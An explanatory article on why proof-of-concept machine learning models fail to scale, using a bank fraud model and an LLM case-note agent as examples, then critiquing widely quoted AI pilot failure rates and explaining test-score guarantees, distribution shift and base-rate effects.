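# Why proof-of-concept machine learning models fail to scale: the gap between a tested model and a deployed system

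## From a tested model to a deployed system

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples and then uses to turn a new input into a prediction, a score or a piece of text. An organisation usually starts with a proof of concept, a small build meant to show that a model can do the task, mostly on past or hand-picked data. A pilot may follow, which is a limited trial with some real users or live data. The last stage is a deployed system, which is the model together with all the software, data feeds and people that let it serve real users. People in the industry tend to say that a model "failed to scale" when it does well in a proof of concept but then never goes live, or goes live and disappoints.

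Suppose a bank handles card payments in many countries, and its data scientists use past payments from one region to build a model that scores how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. The model does well in testing, and the bank decides to run it on every payment in every country, scoring each one while the customer waits at the till.

### What the proof of concept contains

A proof of concept consists of a data extract, a training run, a set of payments kept back for testing, and a score. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) describes one that researchers at MIT built with the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank supplied a log of about 900 million card transactions covering roughly three years. The fraud reports were in separate daily files without transaction numbers, so the team had to match each report to a payment by card number,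 date and amount. They matched 111,897 of the 122,913 reports that concerned fraudulent use of a card number, and these matches became the labels, the right answers from which the model learns.

A feature is one input value a model uses, such as the number of payments a card made in the past hour. Wedge and colleagues next used software to generate 236 features, some from the payment itself and some from the card's history, such as its average spend or the number of countries where it had been used. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 2.66 million payments. They used another 326,000 to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats a payment as fraud, and kept 1.85 million for the test. Scoring a model on stored data held out of training is called offline evaluation.

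Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraud. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The team picked the threshold with the highest precision among those with a recall of at least 0.89. On the test payments, precision was 0.41, compared with about 0.12 for the system BBVA was already running.

That is a good result, but all 1.85 million payments came from cards with at least one recorded fraud. About 1 in 43 payments on those cards was fraudulent, compared with about 1 in 7,400 in the full log. Precision falls when fraud is rarer, because there are more honest payments that could trigger false alarms for each fraudulent one, so 0.41 is not a forecast of precision across all the bank's payments.

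The imagined bank has another such problem because its test payments all came from one region. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank reported that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require the strong identity checks that apply inside it. A model built on payments within the area would have few examples of the riskier kind. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between a model's test data and the data it receives in use.

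Wedge and colleagues put a test on live production data under "next steps".

### What live payments require

*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a survey of published case studies, divides the work into data management, model learning, verification and deployment, and notes that in practice these stages overlap and feed back into each other. A proof of concept includes some version of every stage except deployment. Following one payment through the bank is the easiest way to see what deployment involves.

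The deployed model needs a live feed of payment details, whereas the proof of concept read them from a file. Other teams usually own the sources of this data. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), by staff at the travel site Booking.com, gives the example of an age field on a registration page. If the team that runs the page makes the field optional for its own reasons, a fraud model that relies on age gets worse.

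The system must then compute the features quickly. It can read some directly from the payment, but a feature like "average spend on this card over seven days" needs the card's history. *FeatInsight* (2025), a paper on a feature-management system, describes a large bank with more than 784 such live features and about 4.5 million transactions a day. The software stores running sums and counts in memory and updates them with each new payment, so it doesn't have to reread the history. Computing the features in advance and looking them up takes less computation. Wedge and colleagues simulated this with features refreshed only every 35 days. After they tuned the threshold for monetary savings, the model kept its precision, but savings on the test payments fell by about €67,000.

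Data scientists typically write the training version of a feature in one environment and engineers write the live version in another, so the two can compute the same feature differently. This is called training-serving skew. In a post for the digital bank Nubank, Felipe Almeida gives the example of a feature meant to count a customer's purchases over 30 days whose live version covers only 15 days. In another of his examples, the training data has an empty value where the live system sends a zero. These differences don't cause a crash, so the model still returns a score, but it uses the wrong inputs. One defence is to write each feature once and generate both versions from it, as in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a system for detecting money laundering. Its tests also alter later events and check that earlier feature values stay the same, because a feature that uses future data will look excellent in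 training but be unavailable in live use.

Serving means running the trained model to answer live requests within limits of time and cost. *KONTOGRAPH*'s time limits follow from a European Union regulation that requires instant transfers in euros to complete within ten seconds, and the fraud check gets only part of that time. Fraud checks on card payments get even less. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payment company's fraud system, reports that the system weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds. A large bank may need 10 to 100 fraud checks every second, according to Wedge and colleagues.

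Sometimes the deployed model doesn't return a score, so the bank needs a fallback rule. A proof of concept doesn't require this decision. Refusing payments during an outage blocks honest customers, while approving them lets fraud through. The *fault tolerance* page of Fraudio, a fraud-scoring vendor, recommends setting a two-second timeout on the scoring call and letting payments proceed by default.

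A deployed system must also turn the model's score into an action. Tax and colleagues describe a decision system that combines the score with rules written by fraud investigators, then lets the payment through, asks for extra verification, blocks it, or sends it to an investigator. Investigators have limited hours, and too many false alarms wear them out. Their limited time can be a problem even if the model performs exactly as tested. If a threshold produces 200 alerts a day in one region, it will produce 2,000 across ten similar regions, and the bank may still have the same dozen people to read them.

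Checking whether a decision was right is much harder in the live system than in the test. Tax and colleagues report that notice of a fraud from outside, for example from a card issuer, can take days or weeks to arrive. If the system blocked the payment, notice never arrives, because any fraud was prevented. A bank can work around this by always approving a small random share of payments, which means knowingly letting some fraud through. Without such a sample, it cannot simply recompute its test score on yesterday's traffic.

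Much of monitoring, which means watching a live system's inputs, outputs and results for problems, therefore relies on indirect signs. Almeida recommends logging the features behind every live score, recomputing them with the training code, and comparing the two sets for each payment. Other checks look for values out of range or a sudden change in a feature's usual spread. Tax and colleagues point out that a broken data feed and a real change in customers' behaviour can look alike when the spread changes, although the first calls for a repair and the second for a new model.

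Fraud teams routinely build new models because fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working. *TitAnt* (2019) describes how Ant Financial's system retrains on a fixed schedule, away from live traffic, and then uploads the new model to the server that scores payments. A company that does this regularly needs a pipeline, the chain of programs that collects and checks data, trains the model, tests it and releases it. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, Google's guide for engineers, Zinkevich advises keeping the first model simple and getting this infrastructure right, and warns that newcomers will face more infrastructure problems than they expect.

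A company can take precautions when it releases a new model. In shadow mode, the model scores every live payment, but the decision system does not use the scores. In a staged release, the company gives the new version a small share of traffic first and increases that share only if the measurements stay good. Both methods work best when the company can quickly return to the old version.

Finally, the scoring service needs permission to read customers' payment histories and to stop a payment, and somebody has to grant it. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators and aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, describes sound practice for checking models. The guidance is not binding. Validation generally comes before first use, and someone with enough independence and standing to force changes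 should challenge the model. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, as the imagined bank does when it goes from one region to all of them, it should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls.

### The same path with a rented language model

Since large language models arrived, many companies no longer train their own model but rent one from a developer and pay for each use. The same bank might want an assistant that takes a fraud alert, looks up the customer's recent payments and drafts a case note for the investigator. The proof of concept could take an afternoon, with someone pasting ten old alerts into a chat window and reading the notes the model drafts.

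Most of what the company then builds is a harness, the ordinary software around a language model that supplies context, runs tools, checks permissions and recovers from errors. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness by the decisions it covers, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, and when a task must stop. A model in a harness that lets it act is an agent, or "a model plus a harness" in the words of *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents. The study dates the spread of the term "harness engineering" to February 2026. In the bank's case, the harness would fetch the payment history, withhold the accounts of customers unrelated to the alert, and retry when a database fails to respond.

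Testing changes as well. The fraud detector's test set took almost no work to assemble because the bank already knew the outcomes of the payments, but nobody has 1.85 million correct case notes. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple test cases drawn from real failures. Each case has defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader, which may be code, another model or a person, scores the result. Each case needs several attempts because output varies from run to run. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), and the second figure will matter more to an investigator who relies on the agent daily.

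A test of an agent is always a test of model and harness together, as Anthropic notes, so a score obtained with one harness is weak evidence of how the agent will perform with another. A harness can also become outdated when a better model replaces the one it was built for, because its workarounds assume limits that the new model may not have. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers added resets to the harness. The bank with a rented model has no retraining to manage, but it must retest whenever it switches models. The Federal Reserve's guidance will give it little help, because it excludes generative and agentic AI and leaves the choice of controls to the bank.

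### Three outcomes under one name

"Fails to scale" lumps together at least three different things.

The model may never go live. The bank may have no live source for the history features, the risk department may refuse approval, or the bank may work out the likely savings from the test and decide they are too small. A count of abandoned projects will include that last case, but it seems odd to call it a failure, since finding this out cheaply is a good part of what a proof of concept is for.

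A model may perform worse after deployment than it did in testing. Training-serving skew, distribution shift and misuse can all cause this. Almeida's examples include a fraud model built for online purchases that engineers mistakenly set to score purchases in shops.

A model may also perform as well in deployment as it did in testing and still bring no benefit. Wedge and colleagues caught this problem in the BBVA project because they priced the model's errors before going live. With its first threshold, the new model had more than three times the precision of the old system and missed only slightly more frauds (5,247 against 4,741). But the frauds it missed were large, and the total cost of errors was about €678,000 for the new model against €445,000 for the old. The new model's cost fell, to €255,000, only when they weighted each score by the amount of the payment. Paleyes and colleagues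 give a related case from Booking.com, where models that improved a stand-in measure such as clicks did not always improve the business result it was meant to represent.

Each outcome requires a different measurement. A team can check its records to see whether a model went live. To tell whether the model got worse, the team needs a live score that is fairly comparable with the test score, which is hard to get when labels are delayed or missing. To tell whether the model helped, the team needs a comparison with what would have happened without it. Online evaluation, which measures a model's effect on live users, can supply that comparison, often through an A/B test that randomly gives some users the new version and the rest the old.

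### Three claims and the evidence for them

People who write about this gap tend to make three claims, often together, but one could be true while the others are false.

The best-known claim about proofs of concept is that most of them fail. The published failure rates come mainly from surveys of companies, and they depend on how each survey defined failure and which projects it included. Interviews with the people who deploy models can explain why projects stop, but not how many do.

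Another claim is that most of the work and trouble lies in the code around the model. The classic statement of this claim is "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", a 2015 paper by Google engineers that argues from experience. Technical debt is the future maintenance work a team takes on by building something quickly. Researchers can test the claim about work by measuring the amount of code, computing and working hours. To test the claim about trouble, they need interviews and incident reports from running systems. The findings may differ, since a small piece of code can cause most of the breakdowns.

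The remaining claim, about changed behaviour, is that a good test score often does not carry over to use. Researchers can use theory to identify the conditions under which a score should hold, and controlled experiments to measure how changing one thing, such as the serving software, affects the output. Neither method shows how often scores fail to carry over in practice. Measuring that requires trials and follow-up studies of models in real use, which are slower and cost more to run. Incident reports show how particular systems failed, but they rarely cover systems that kept working.

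## Surveys of how often proofs of concept fail

People who claim that most proofs of concept fail usually cite a percentage, most often 80, 87, 88 or 95. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) found a lower rate of outright failure. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 782 heads of IT infrastructure and operations, the people who keep a company's computers and networks running. Of their AI use cases, 28% fully succeeded and met expectations of financial return, 20% failed outright, and the other 52% fell in between.

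Most of the surveys behind the famous percentages count a project as either in production, meaning live use, or not, so they have no separate category for a tool that works but saves less than its sponsors hoped. Gartner's survey has different limitations. It covers a single department, and respondents judged their own projects against their own hopes, so a more optimistic company can report more failures from the same results. Melanie Freeze, the Gartner director who presented the results, said that many leaders with failed projects blamed having "expected too much, too fast".

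The result also depends a lot on whether a survey counts leaders or use cases. In the same survey, about one AI use case in five failed, but 57% of the leaders reported at least one failure and 77% reported at least one success. A journalist could therefore truthfully write that AI had failed for most of these leaders or that it had succeeded for most of them.

### The denominator problem

People who quote a failure rate often change the denominator without noticing. Suppose nine small companies each run two pilots and drop one, while a tenth company runs 100 pilots and drops 90. Only 10% of the companies drop most of their pilots, the average company drops 54% of its pilots, and the companies together drop 84% of all 118 pilots. All three figures are correct, and any of them could be reported as the "AI failure rate".

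This is roughly what happened to the 42% in S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025). The firm's researchers asked people what percentage of the AI proofs of concept at their organisation it abandons before production, to the best of their knowledge. At 42% of companies the answer was a majority, up from 17% a year earlier. The average answer was 46%. So the 42% is a share of companies, and the figure for projects is the less famous 46%. (The same report has another 46%, for companies where generative AI had no "strong positive impact" on any business objective. The two are easy to mix up.)

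Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, wrote that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots, but the 42% is a share of companies, not of pilots. Lazzaro (2025), in *'AI fatigue' is settling in as companies' proofs of concept increasingly fail*, reported the unit correctly but dated the rise from 2024 to "so far this year". S&P Global collected the later answers between 21 October and 25 November 2024 and the earlier ones in late 2023, so respondents were describing projects that used models from 2024 or before.

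The rise from 17% to 42% could exaggerate a small change, because it counts companies that dropped more than half of their projects. If every company went from dropping 45% of its projects to dropping 55%, the count would go from zero to 100%. Companies also had many more projects to drop. S&P Global (2025), in an earlier summary of the same survey of 1,006 professionals in North America and Europe, reported that 60% of organisations investing in AI had generative AI in production, compared with 41% a year before. The analysts blame haste for the higher failure rate. They may be right, but a company that tries many more ideas will probably try some weaker ones, and both its successes and its failures will increase.

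Comparisons between the survey's respondents are somewhat more reliable than the failure rate itself, because everyone answered the same question. When choosing projects, 54% of organisations with below-average failure rates considered whether they had the data, compared with 42% of those with above-average rates. An emphasis on fast delivery made no apparent difference. These are correlations, and may only reflect that well-run companies do many things better.

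Deloitte's 25% has been misreported in the same way. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025, asking them to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments, such as pilots and test cases, had gone into production. A quarter of respondents said 40% or more. The 25% is therefore a share of respondents, each speaking for an organisation, not of pilots. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) presents it as a share of pilots in its title, although the article mentions the 40% threshold.

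Deloitte's published figure is too imprecise to show what share of experiments went live. If the top quarter of organisations had each moved exactly 40% of their experiments into production and the rest had moved none, the average would be 10%. If the top quarter had moved all of theirs and the rest just under 40%, the average would be close to 55%. The headline's 25% falls within that range, but so does 50%.

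Of Deloitte's respondents, 54% expected to pass the 40% mark within three to six months. They may have been too optimistic, but many of the experiments were plainly unfinished, and the fact that they weren't yet in production doesn't mean they had failed.

### Where the older figures came from

The 87% goes back to VentureBeat (2019), an account of a conference panel with Deborah Leff of IBM and Chris Chapo of the clothing retailer Gap. The writer asks why only 13% of data science projects reach production, but gives no source, date or project count for the figure. It may come from Karl Rexer's 2017 survey of data scientists, in which 13% said their models *always* get deployed, though the match could be a coincidence. If it does come from that survey, the 87% counted as failures would include data scientists who deploy nine models out of ten.

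Chapo's story from that panel is more instructive than the percentage. Gap's data scientists had built a model of which clothing sizes each market needed and handed it to an engineer, who rewrote it in another programming language and put it live. The deployed version was then broken for three and a half years before anyone noticed. A survey that counts models reaching production would include it in the 13% that do.

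A related figure, 85%, seems to have begun as a forecast. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces it to a February 2018 press release in which Gartner predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. Later writers shortened this to "85% of AI projects fail" and presented it as a finding, although a project can produce some biased results and still go live and make money.

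The estimate that more than 80% of AI projects fail gained its authority when the American research institute RAND repeated it in 2024. RAND interviewed people about why projects fail but did not measure how often they do. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* correctly attributes the figure to research that RAND cited. Citing RAND for the rate therefore adds no evidence to the earlier estimates.

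Sources disagree about where the 88% figure comes from. Kahn credits it to the consultancy Capgemini in 2023. Forte Group's *From 33 prototypes to 4 production models*, a software vendor's blog post, credits it to a 2025 survey of nearly 3,000 decision-makers by the market-research firm IDC. But IBM's *Data and AI Virtual Forum* was already advertising a talk in 2020 with the unsourced claim that 88% of data science projects fail to get past proof of concept.

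IDC's version is at least based on a calculation. For every 33 pilots, 4 were in production, or 12%. IDC's *Time for the AI Pivot* reports that firms averaged about 37 pilots, with about 5 in production, or 14%, but it credits a trade website for what IDC itself had reported. Both percentages divide total deployments by total pilots, so companies with dozens of pilots weigh heavily in them, as the tenth company did in the example above. Forte Group adds that only 4 of the 33 will "ever reach production". A survey taken at one moment cannot show that, because some of the other 29 pilots were presumably still running.

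In a newer forecast reported by APMdigest, Gartner expected companies to abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025, citing poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs and unclear business value. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* later put the figure at 50% or more by the end of the previous year and gave the same four reasons in the same order. If the 50% is right, the forecast was much too low.

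### The MIT NANDA report

In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, a higher figure than any of these. Their source was *The GenAI Divide*, a report dated July 2025 from Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab that develops infrastructure for AI agents to find and work with one another. Technology shares fell that week, and Kahn and others cited the report as one reason.

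The research ran from January to June 2025. According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'*, the team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, held 52 interviews with representatives of organisations, and collected 153 survey answers from senior leaders at four conferences. Kahn's article in Fortune gave the figures as 150 interviews and 350 survey answers. Wiblin (2026) says in a podcast episode about the report that Fortune never corrected these larger numbers and that dozens of other outlets repeated them. Few reporters could have checked them, since the link to the report led to a form for requesting a copy.

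The 95% failure figure concerns custom, task-specific tools. Of the organisations in the sample, 60% had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had one in production. The figure therefore counts the 80% that never ran a pilot as failures. Among the 20% that did, the success rate was 25%, so at most 75% failed. The success rate was higher for general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which about 80% of organisations had explored or piloted and nearly 40% had deployed.

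Another pair of numbers in the report contradicts the headline 5% success rate for pilots. According to Kahn, tools bought from a vendor succeeded 67% of the time, and tools built in-house succeeded a third as often, or about 22% of the time. If those figures are even roughly right, the overall rate cannot be far below 22%, whatever the mix of the two.

The definition of success is also demanding. An implementation counted only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or on profit and loss, and Wiblin reports that it had to do so within six months. The report also says that large enterprises take nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, so a typical pilot at a large company would miss the deadline even if it went to plan. The report also uses the 5% figure for both the share of organisations with a tool in production and the share of pilots "extracting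 millions in value". A tool can easily be in production without extracting that much value, as the bank's fraud model nearly was.

The sample also appears to be small. It is unclear from the report which group of respondents the 5% describes, but Wiblin thinks it was the 52 interviews. Five percent of 52 is two or three organisations. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 16%. The critics' preferred figure is even less certain. If a fifth of the 52 had a pilot, that is about ten organisations, and three successes out of ten give an interval of about 11% to 60%. These intervals assume a random sample, but people who attend conferences or agree to be interviewed about AI are not one, and the resulting error could go in either direction.

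Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, read the report several times and could not work out where the 95% figure came from. He pointed out that "unsuccessful," as the report defines it, does not mean zero returns, and he called on the project to release its data or retract the report. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, Raynovich quotes Werbach at length and adds other complaints, including that a chart scores industries from 0 to 4 without explaining the scale.

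Raynovich's counter-evidence is weak, though. His research firm, Futuriom, has a database of more than 130 companies that report gains from AI, and he concludes that a 95% failure rate is "just not possible". He admits that the database leans towards successes. A list of successes cannot refute a 95% failure rate without a count of all the companies that tried AI. If 2,600 companies tried it and 95% failed, 130 would still have succeeded.

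Wiblin's most serious charge is a conflict of interest. All four authors were working on AI agents in some capacity, and the report concludes that current tools fail because they don't learn or remember, then recommends agent frameworks, including NANDA, as the solution. Kahn also noticed this incentive but saw no sign that it had skewed the results. Wiblin himself overstates the success rate when he says that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit". The definition of success also counts productivity gains, and the figure is based on perhaps three companies.

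The report may still be useful to an investor who wants to know what share of all companies, including those that never tried it, have made a large, measurable gain from custom generative AI. A believable answer is about 5% in early 2025, though that estimate is very uncertain. Limited gains were not a new finding. In S&P Global's much larger survey, only 19% of organisations using generative AI saw a strong positive impact on most of their objectives. The arithmetic above does not affect Kahn's main point, which was that the report attributed the problem more to how companies used the tools than to the models. It does show that "95% of AI pilots fail" is a false description of what the researchers found.

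### Surveys with happier results

IDC's 12% came from work for the computer maker Lenovo, but Lenovo announced that in the following year's edition, 46% of AI proofs of concept had already reached production. Lenovo commissioned that survey, which had 3,120 respondents, according to its infographic (2025).

The reported rate almost quadrupled in a year, which may be because models got much better and companies learned from their early attempts. But the rate also rises when a company removes inactive pilots from its list. A company with 4 of its 33 pilots in production has a rate of 12%. If it removes 24 inactive pilots, the rate becomes 4 out of 9, or 44%, without any new deployments. Nothing shows that respondents did this, but survey totals alone can't distinguish a company that deployed more pilots from one that shortened its list.

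Lenovo's findings are also less encouraging once adoption is counted. Tech Edition, drawing on those findings, reports that about half of pilots reach production and that the intended users adopt only half of those, so about a quarter of pilots are actually used.

*Only a handful of generative AI projects make it into production*, an ITPro article, reports on a survey of 600 data leaders by the software company Informatica. The survey found that 38% of AI projects were in production, and that 67% of firms had seen fewer than half of their generative AI pilots reach production. In S&P Global's survey, the average company had abandoned 46% of its proofs of concept and had either deployed the other 54% or was still working on them. These three surveys put the share of projects that reach production at around half or somewhat less, which makes IDC's 12% the outlier. They all rely on one person's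 estimate for a whole organisation, and that person may not hear about every pilot that stopped.

Survey respondents are more positive about AI's benefits than about its deployment. In Deloitte's survey, 66% said AI was improving efficiency and productivity, though only 20% said it was increasing revenue. In S&P Global's survey, 74% reported a positive impact on managing costs, down from 79% the year before. A respondent whose company abandoned eight projects and kept two good ones can accurately report both a high failure rate and a positive impact.

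Official statistics on adoption don't show how often proofs of concept fail either. The US Census Bureau has a proper sample of American businesses, unlike the surveys above, but its regular business survey asks firms whether they use AI. The company with two good projects would answer yes, and the survey would not record the eight projects that ended.

### When stopping is the right result

In Packt's *Why AI projects fail*, a data scientist at a drug company objects to treating every undeployed model as a failed project, and compares such models with vaccines, over 80% of which fail in development. Drug companies plan for these failures by testing many candidates, stopping most of them before spending much, and earning the money back on the few that work.

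Whether a high failure rate is acceptable for AI pilots depends on what they cost, which the rate doesn't measure. Forte Group puts the cost of a pilot at between $500,000 and $2 million. At $500,000 each, 33 pilots cost $16.5 million, and the 4 that reach production must earn a little over $4 million each to cover the total. At $2 million each, those 4 must earn $16.5 million each. A large bank might quite easily earn the smaller amount from a good fraud model. An 88% failure rate would hardly matter for a pilot that takes an afternoon, like the one for case notes.

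A very low failure rate might be a bad sign, since a company can achieve one by testing only ideas it is already sure of. The serious failures are pilots that drag on for a year with nobody willing to end them, and systems that go live and then cause harm or have no effect. None of the abandonment rates distinguishes a pilot that stopped after three weeks for a good reason from one that ran out of money after eighteen months.

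People often say that AI projects fail at twice the rate of other technology projects, and RAND has repeated the comparison. But ordinary IT projects often fall short too. The consultancy McKinsey found that about half of IT projects with budgets above $15 million overspend, and that large projects on average run 45% over budget and deliver 56% less value than predicted. The average large IT project would therefore also fail Gartner's test of full success, which requires meeting the expected return.

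The comparison is uneven because the two kinds of project are at different stages. A large IT project has already won approval and a budget, and by then a company has thrown out the worst ideas. A proof of concept comes before that decision. It would be fairer to compare an IT project with an AI project that the company has decided to deploy, because at that stage the two are much the same kind of work. INFORMS (2024), the professional society for operations research, says in an article on project failures that successful data science projects eventually turn into software and systems engineering projects. They then face the usual risk of running late and over budget.

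### Who pays for the numbers

Almost everyone who publishes a failure rate sells something meant to lower it. Dell's *Avoid AI Pilot Failure* opens with MIT's 95% failure rate, then offers Dell's five best practices. Capgemini's *Why 95% of AI agents never reach production* ends with a form for the reader's contact details. In an interview for CIO & Leader's *88% of AI projects never leave the lab*, a Lenovo executive blamed the failures partly on weak computing, networking and storage, all of which Lenovo sells, and recommended the company's workshops for choosing projects.

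Survey sponsors tend to report obstacles that their own products address. Informatica sells data-management software, and data quality is high on its list of obstacles. The NANDA researchers build agents with memory and found that tools without memory were the problem. This overlap doesn't make the numbers false, and a company that sells storage may know a good deal about projects that failed for lack of it. But a commercial interest gives sponsors a reason to choose questions that produce alarming rates, and to leave a shaky figure in circulation once it has become useful.

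Encouraging results can also help a vendor sell. Lenovo announced the 46% figure with a projected return of $2.79 for every dollar invested, so it could use one year's survey to worry customers and the next year's to encourage them. Gartner, Deloitte and S&P Global sell advice or research and have less at stake in any particular answer, which is one reason to prefer their surveys. Their questions are also easier to find.

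A better study would list every pilot that a random sample of companies started in one quarter and follow each for two years, recording when and why it stopped and what it had cost by then. Researchers could then calculate the failure rate from all the pilots started, and slow projects would have time to finish. However, the models would be out of date by the end of the study.

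## What theory says about test scores after deployment

Gap's clothing-size model did not work after deployment. Statistical theory gives quite exact conditions under which a deployed model should perform as well as it did in testing.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose the bank tests a finished fraud model on 10,000 stored payments that played no part in training. The share it gets right is an estimate of its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over the whole stream of payments from which the bank drew the test set. Another 10,000 payments would have given a slightly different score. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how far off such an estimate is likely to be:

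P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Here n is the number of test cases and t is any margin of error. For 10,000 independent cases, the right-hand side falls to 5% when t is about 0.014. So with 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy.

The bound holds for any model, however complicated, and whether the bank handles a million payments a year or a billion. Halving the margin takes four times as many test cases, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. The margin is 4.3 points with 1,000 cases and 19 points with 50, the upper end of the range Anthropic suggests for a first test of an agent. Fifty cases are enough to notice that an agent is badly broken, but not to tell one that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

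A test set can also contain fewer useful cases than its size suggests. Recall depends only on the fraudulent payments, so if 1% of the 10,000 test payments are fraudulent, the bank measures recall on 100 cases, with a margin of about 14 points. Payments made with the same card resemble one another, so 10,000 payments from 500 cards carry less information than 10,000 payments from different cards.

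The guarantee covers the live system only if live payments come from the same distribution as the test payments. If they don't, more test data can't fix the problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how well the model performs on the old payments.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Write x for a payment's features and y for its outcome, fraud or honest. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

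p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

The term p(y | x) is the chance of each outcome given the features, and p(x | y) is the distribution of the features among frauds or among honest payments.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so p_test(x) ≠ p_live(x), but the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y | x), stays the same. This will happen to the bank if it adds a region whose customers shop abroad more, but where a foreign purchase is as risky as in its existing regions. Suppose the model is right on 98% of domestic payments and 80% of foreign ones. If 5% of the test payments were foreign, its test accuracy was 97.1%. If half the live payments are foreign, its accuracy will fall to 89%, even though it is as accurate as before on each type of payment. Training-serving skew can also lower accuracy, even when customers haven't changed, because the live software gives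 the model different inputs.

*Dive into Deep Learning* describes an extreme case in which a start-up was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used student donors as the healthy group. A model could have separated the two groups almost perfectly using differences in age, hormone levels and lifestyle, but that would not have helped with real patients. The company wasted a significant sum of money.

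In label shift, outcomes become more or less frequent, but cases with a given outcome look the same. Formally, p_test(y) ≠ p_live(y), while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, if police arrest half of a fraud gang and the rest keep using the same methods, fraud becomes rarer but fraudulent payments look the same.

In concept shift, the relation between x and y itself changes: p_test(y | x) ≠ p_live(y | x). The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) found that card payments on which the customer passed a strong identity check had lower fraud rates than those without one. Credit transfers with the check had higher fraud rates than those without, probably because banks apply it mainly to larger and riskier transfers. A model that learned from card payments to treat the check as a sign of lower risk would therefore make systematic errors on transfers. The relation could also change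 over time, since the EBA warns of a rise in frauds that manipulate customers into sending the money themselves.

Concept shift is the hardest of these for any model, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between features and outcomes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which all cats become dogs overnight and all dogs become cats. Every answer that was correct yesterday is now wrong, but because the pictures have not changed, detecting the shift would require new labels rather than a check on the inputs.

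Expanding a fraud model to new countries probably involves all three kinds at once, which makes the formulas tidier than the problem.

### Rare frauds and false alarms

If the shift is purely in the frequency of fraud, the bank can calculate the damage before going live. Let π be the share of payments that are fraudulent, s the sensitivity (another name for recall), and c the specificity, which is the share of honest payments that the model correctly leaves alone. Then Bayes' theorem gives the precision of the alerts:

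precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a test set in which the team has made 20% of the payments fraudulent. Here is what the same detector does with a million payments at different rates of fraud:

| Share of fraud | Frauds flagged | Honest payments flagged | Total alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (test) | 180,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 | 82% |
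| 1% (live) | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 | 15% |
| 0.015% (live) | 135 | 49,993 | 50,128 | 0.3% |

The detector is equally good in every row. In the test, 82% of its alerts were fraud. At a fraud rate of 1%, a bank with a million payments a day gets 58,500 alerts a day, of which 9,000 (15%) are fraud. If each alert takes five minutes to read, the bank needs about 600 investigators working eight-hour days.

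Accuracy does not show this. It rises from 94% in the test to 95% when 1% of payments are fraudulent, because a larger share of payments are honest and the detector is slightly better on those. A model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

The actual rate can be much lower than 1%. In the EBA and ECB's data, about 0.015% of card payments by number were fraudulent (last row of the table). At that rate, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.99% for half of its alerts to be real.

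The BBVA model's precision of 41% was measured on cards with at least one recorded fraud. If its error rates are the same on the full log, the same calculation puts its precision there at about 0.4%. The true figure could well be higher, because legitimate payments on cards with no fraud may look less suspicious. In that case p(x | y) would have changed, so the calculation would not apply and the bank would have to measure precision on the full log.

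When the target is rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a hypothetical small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would have to limit false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of break-ins at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

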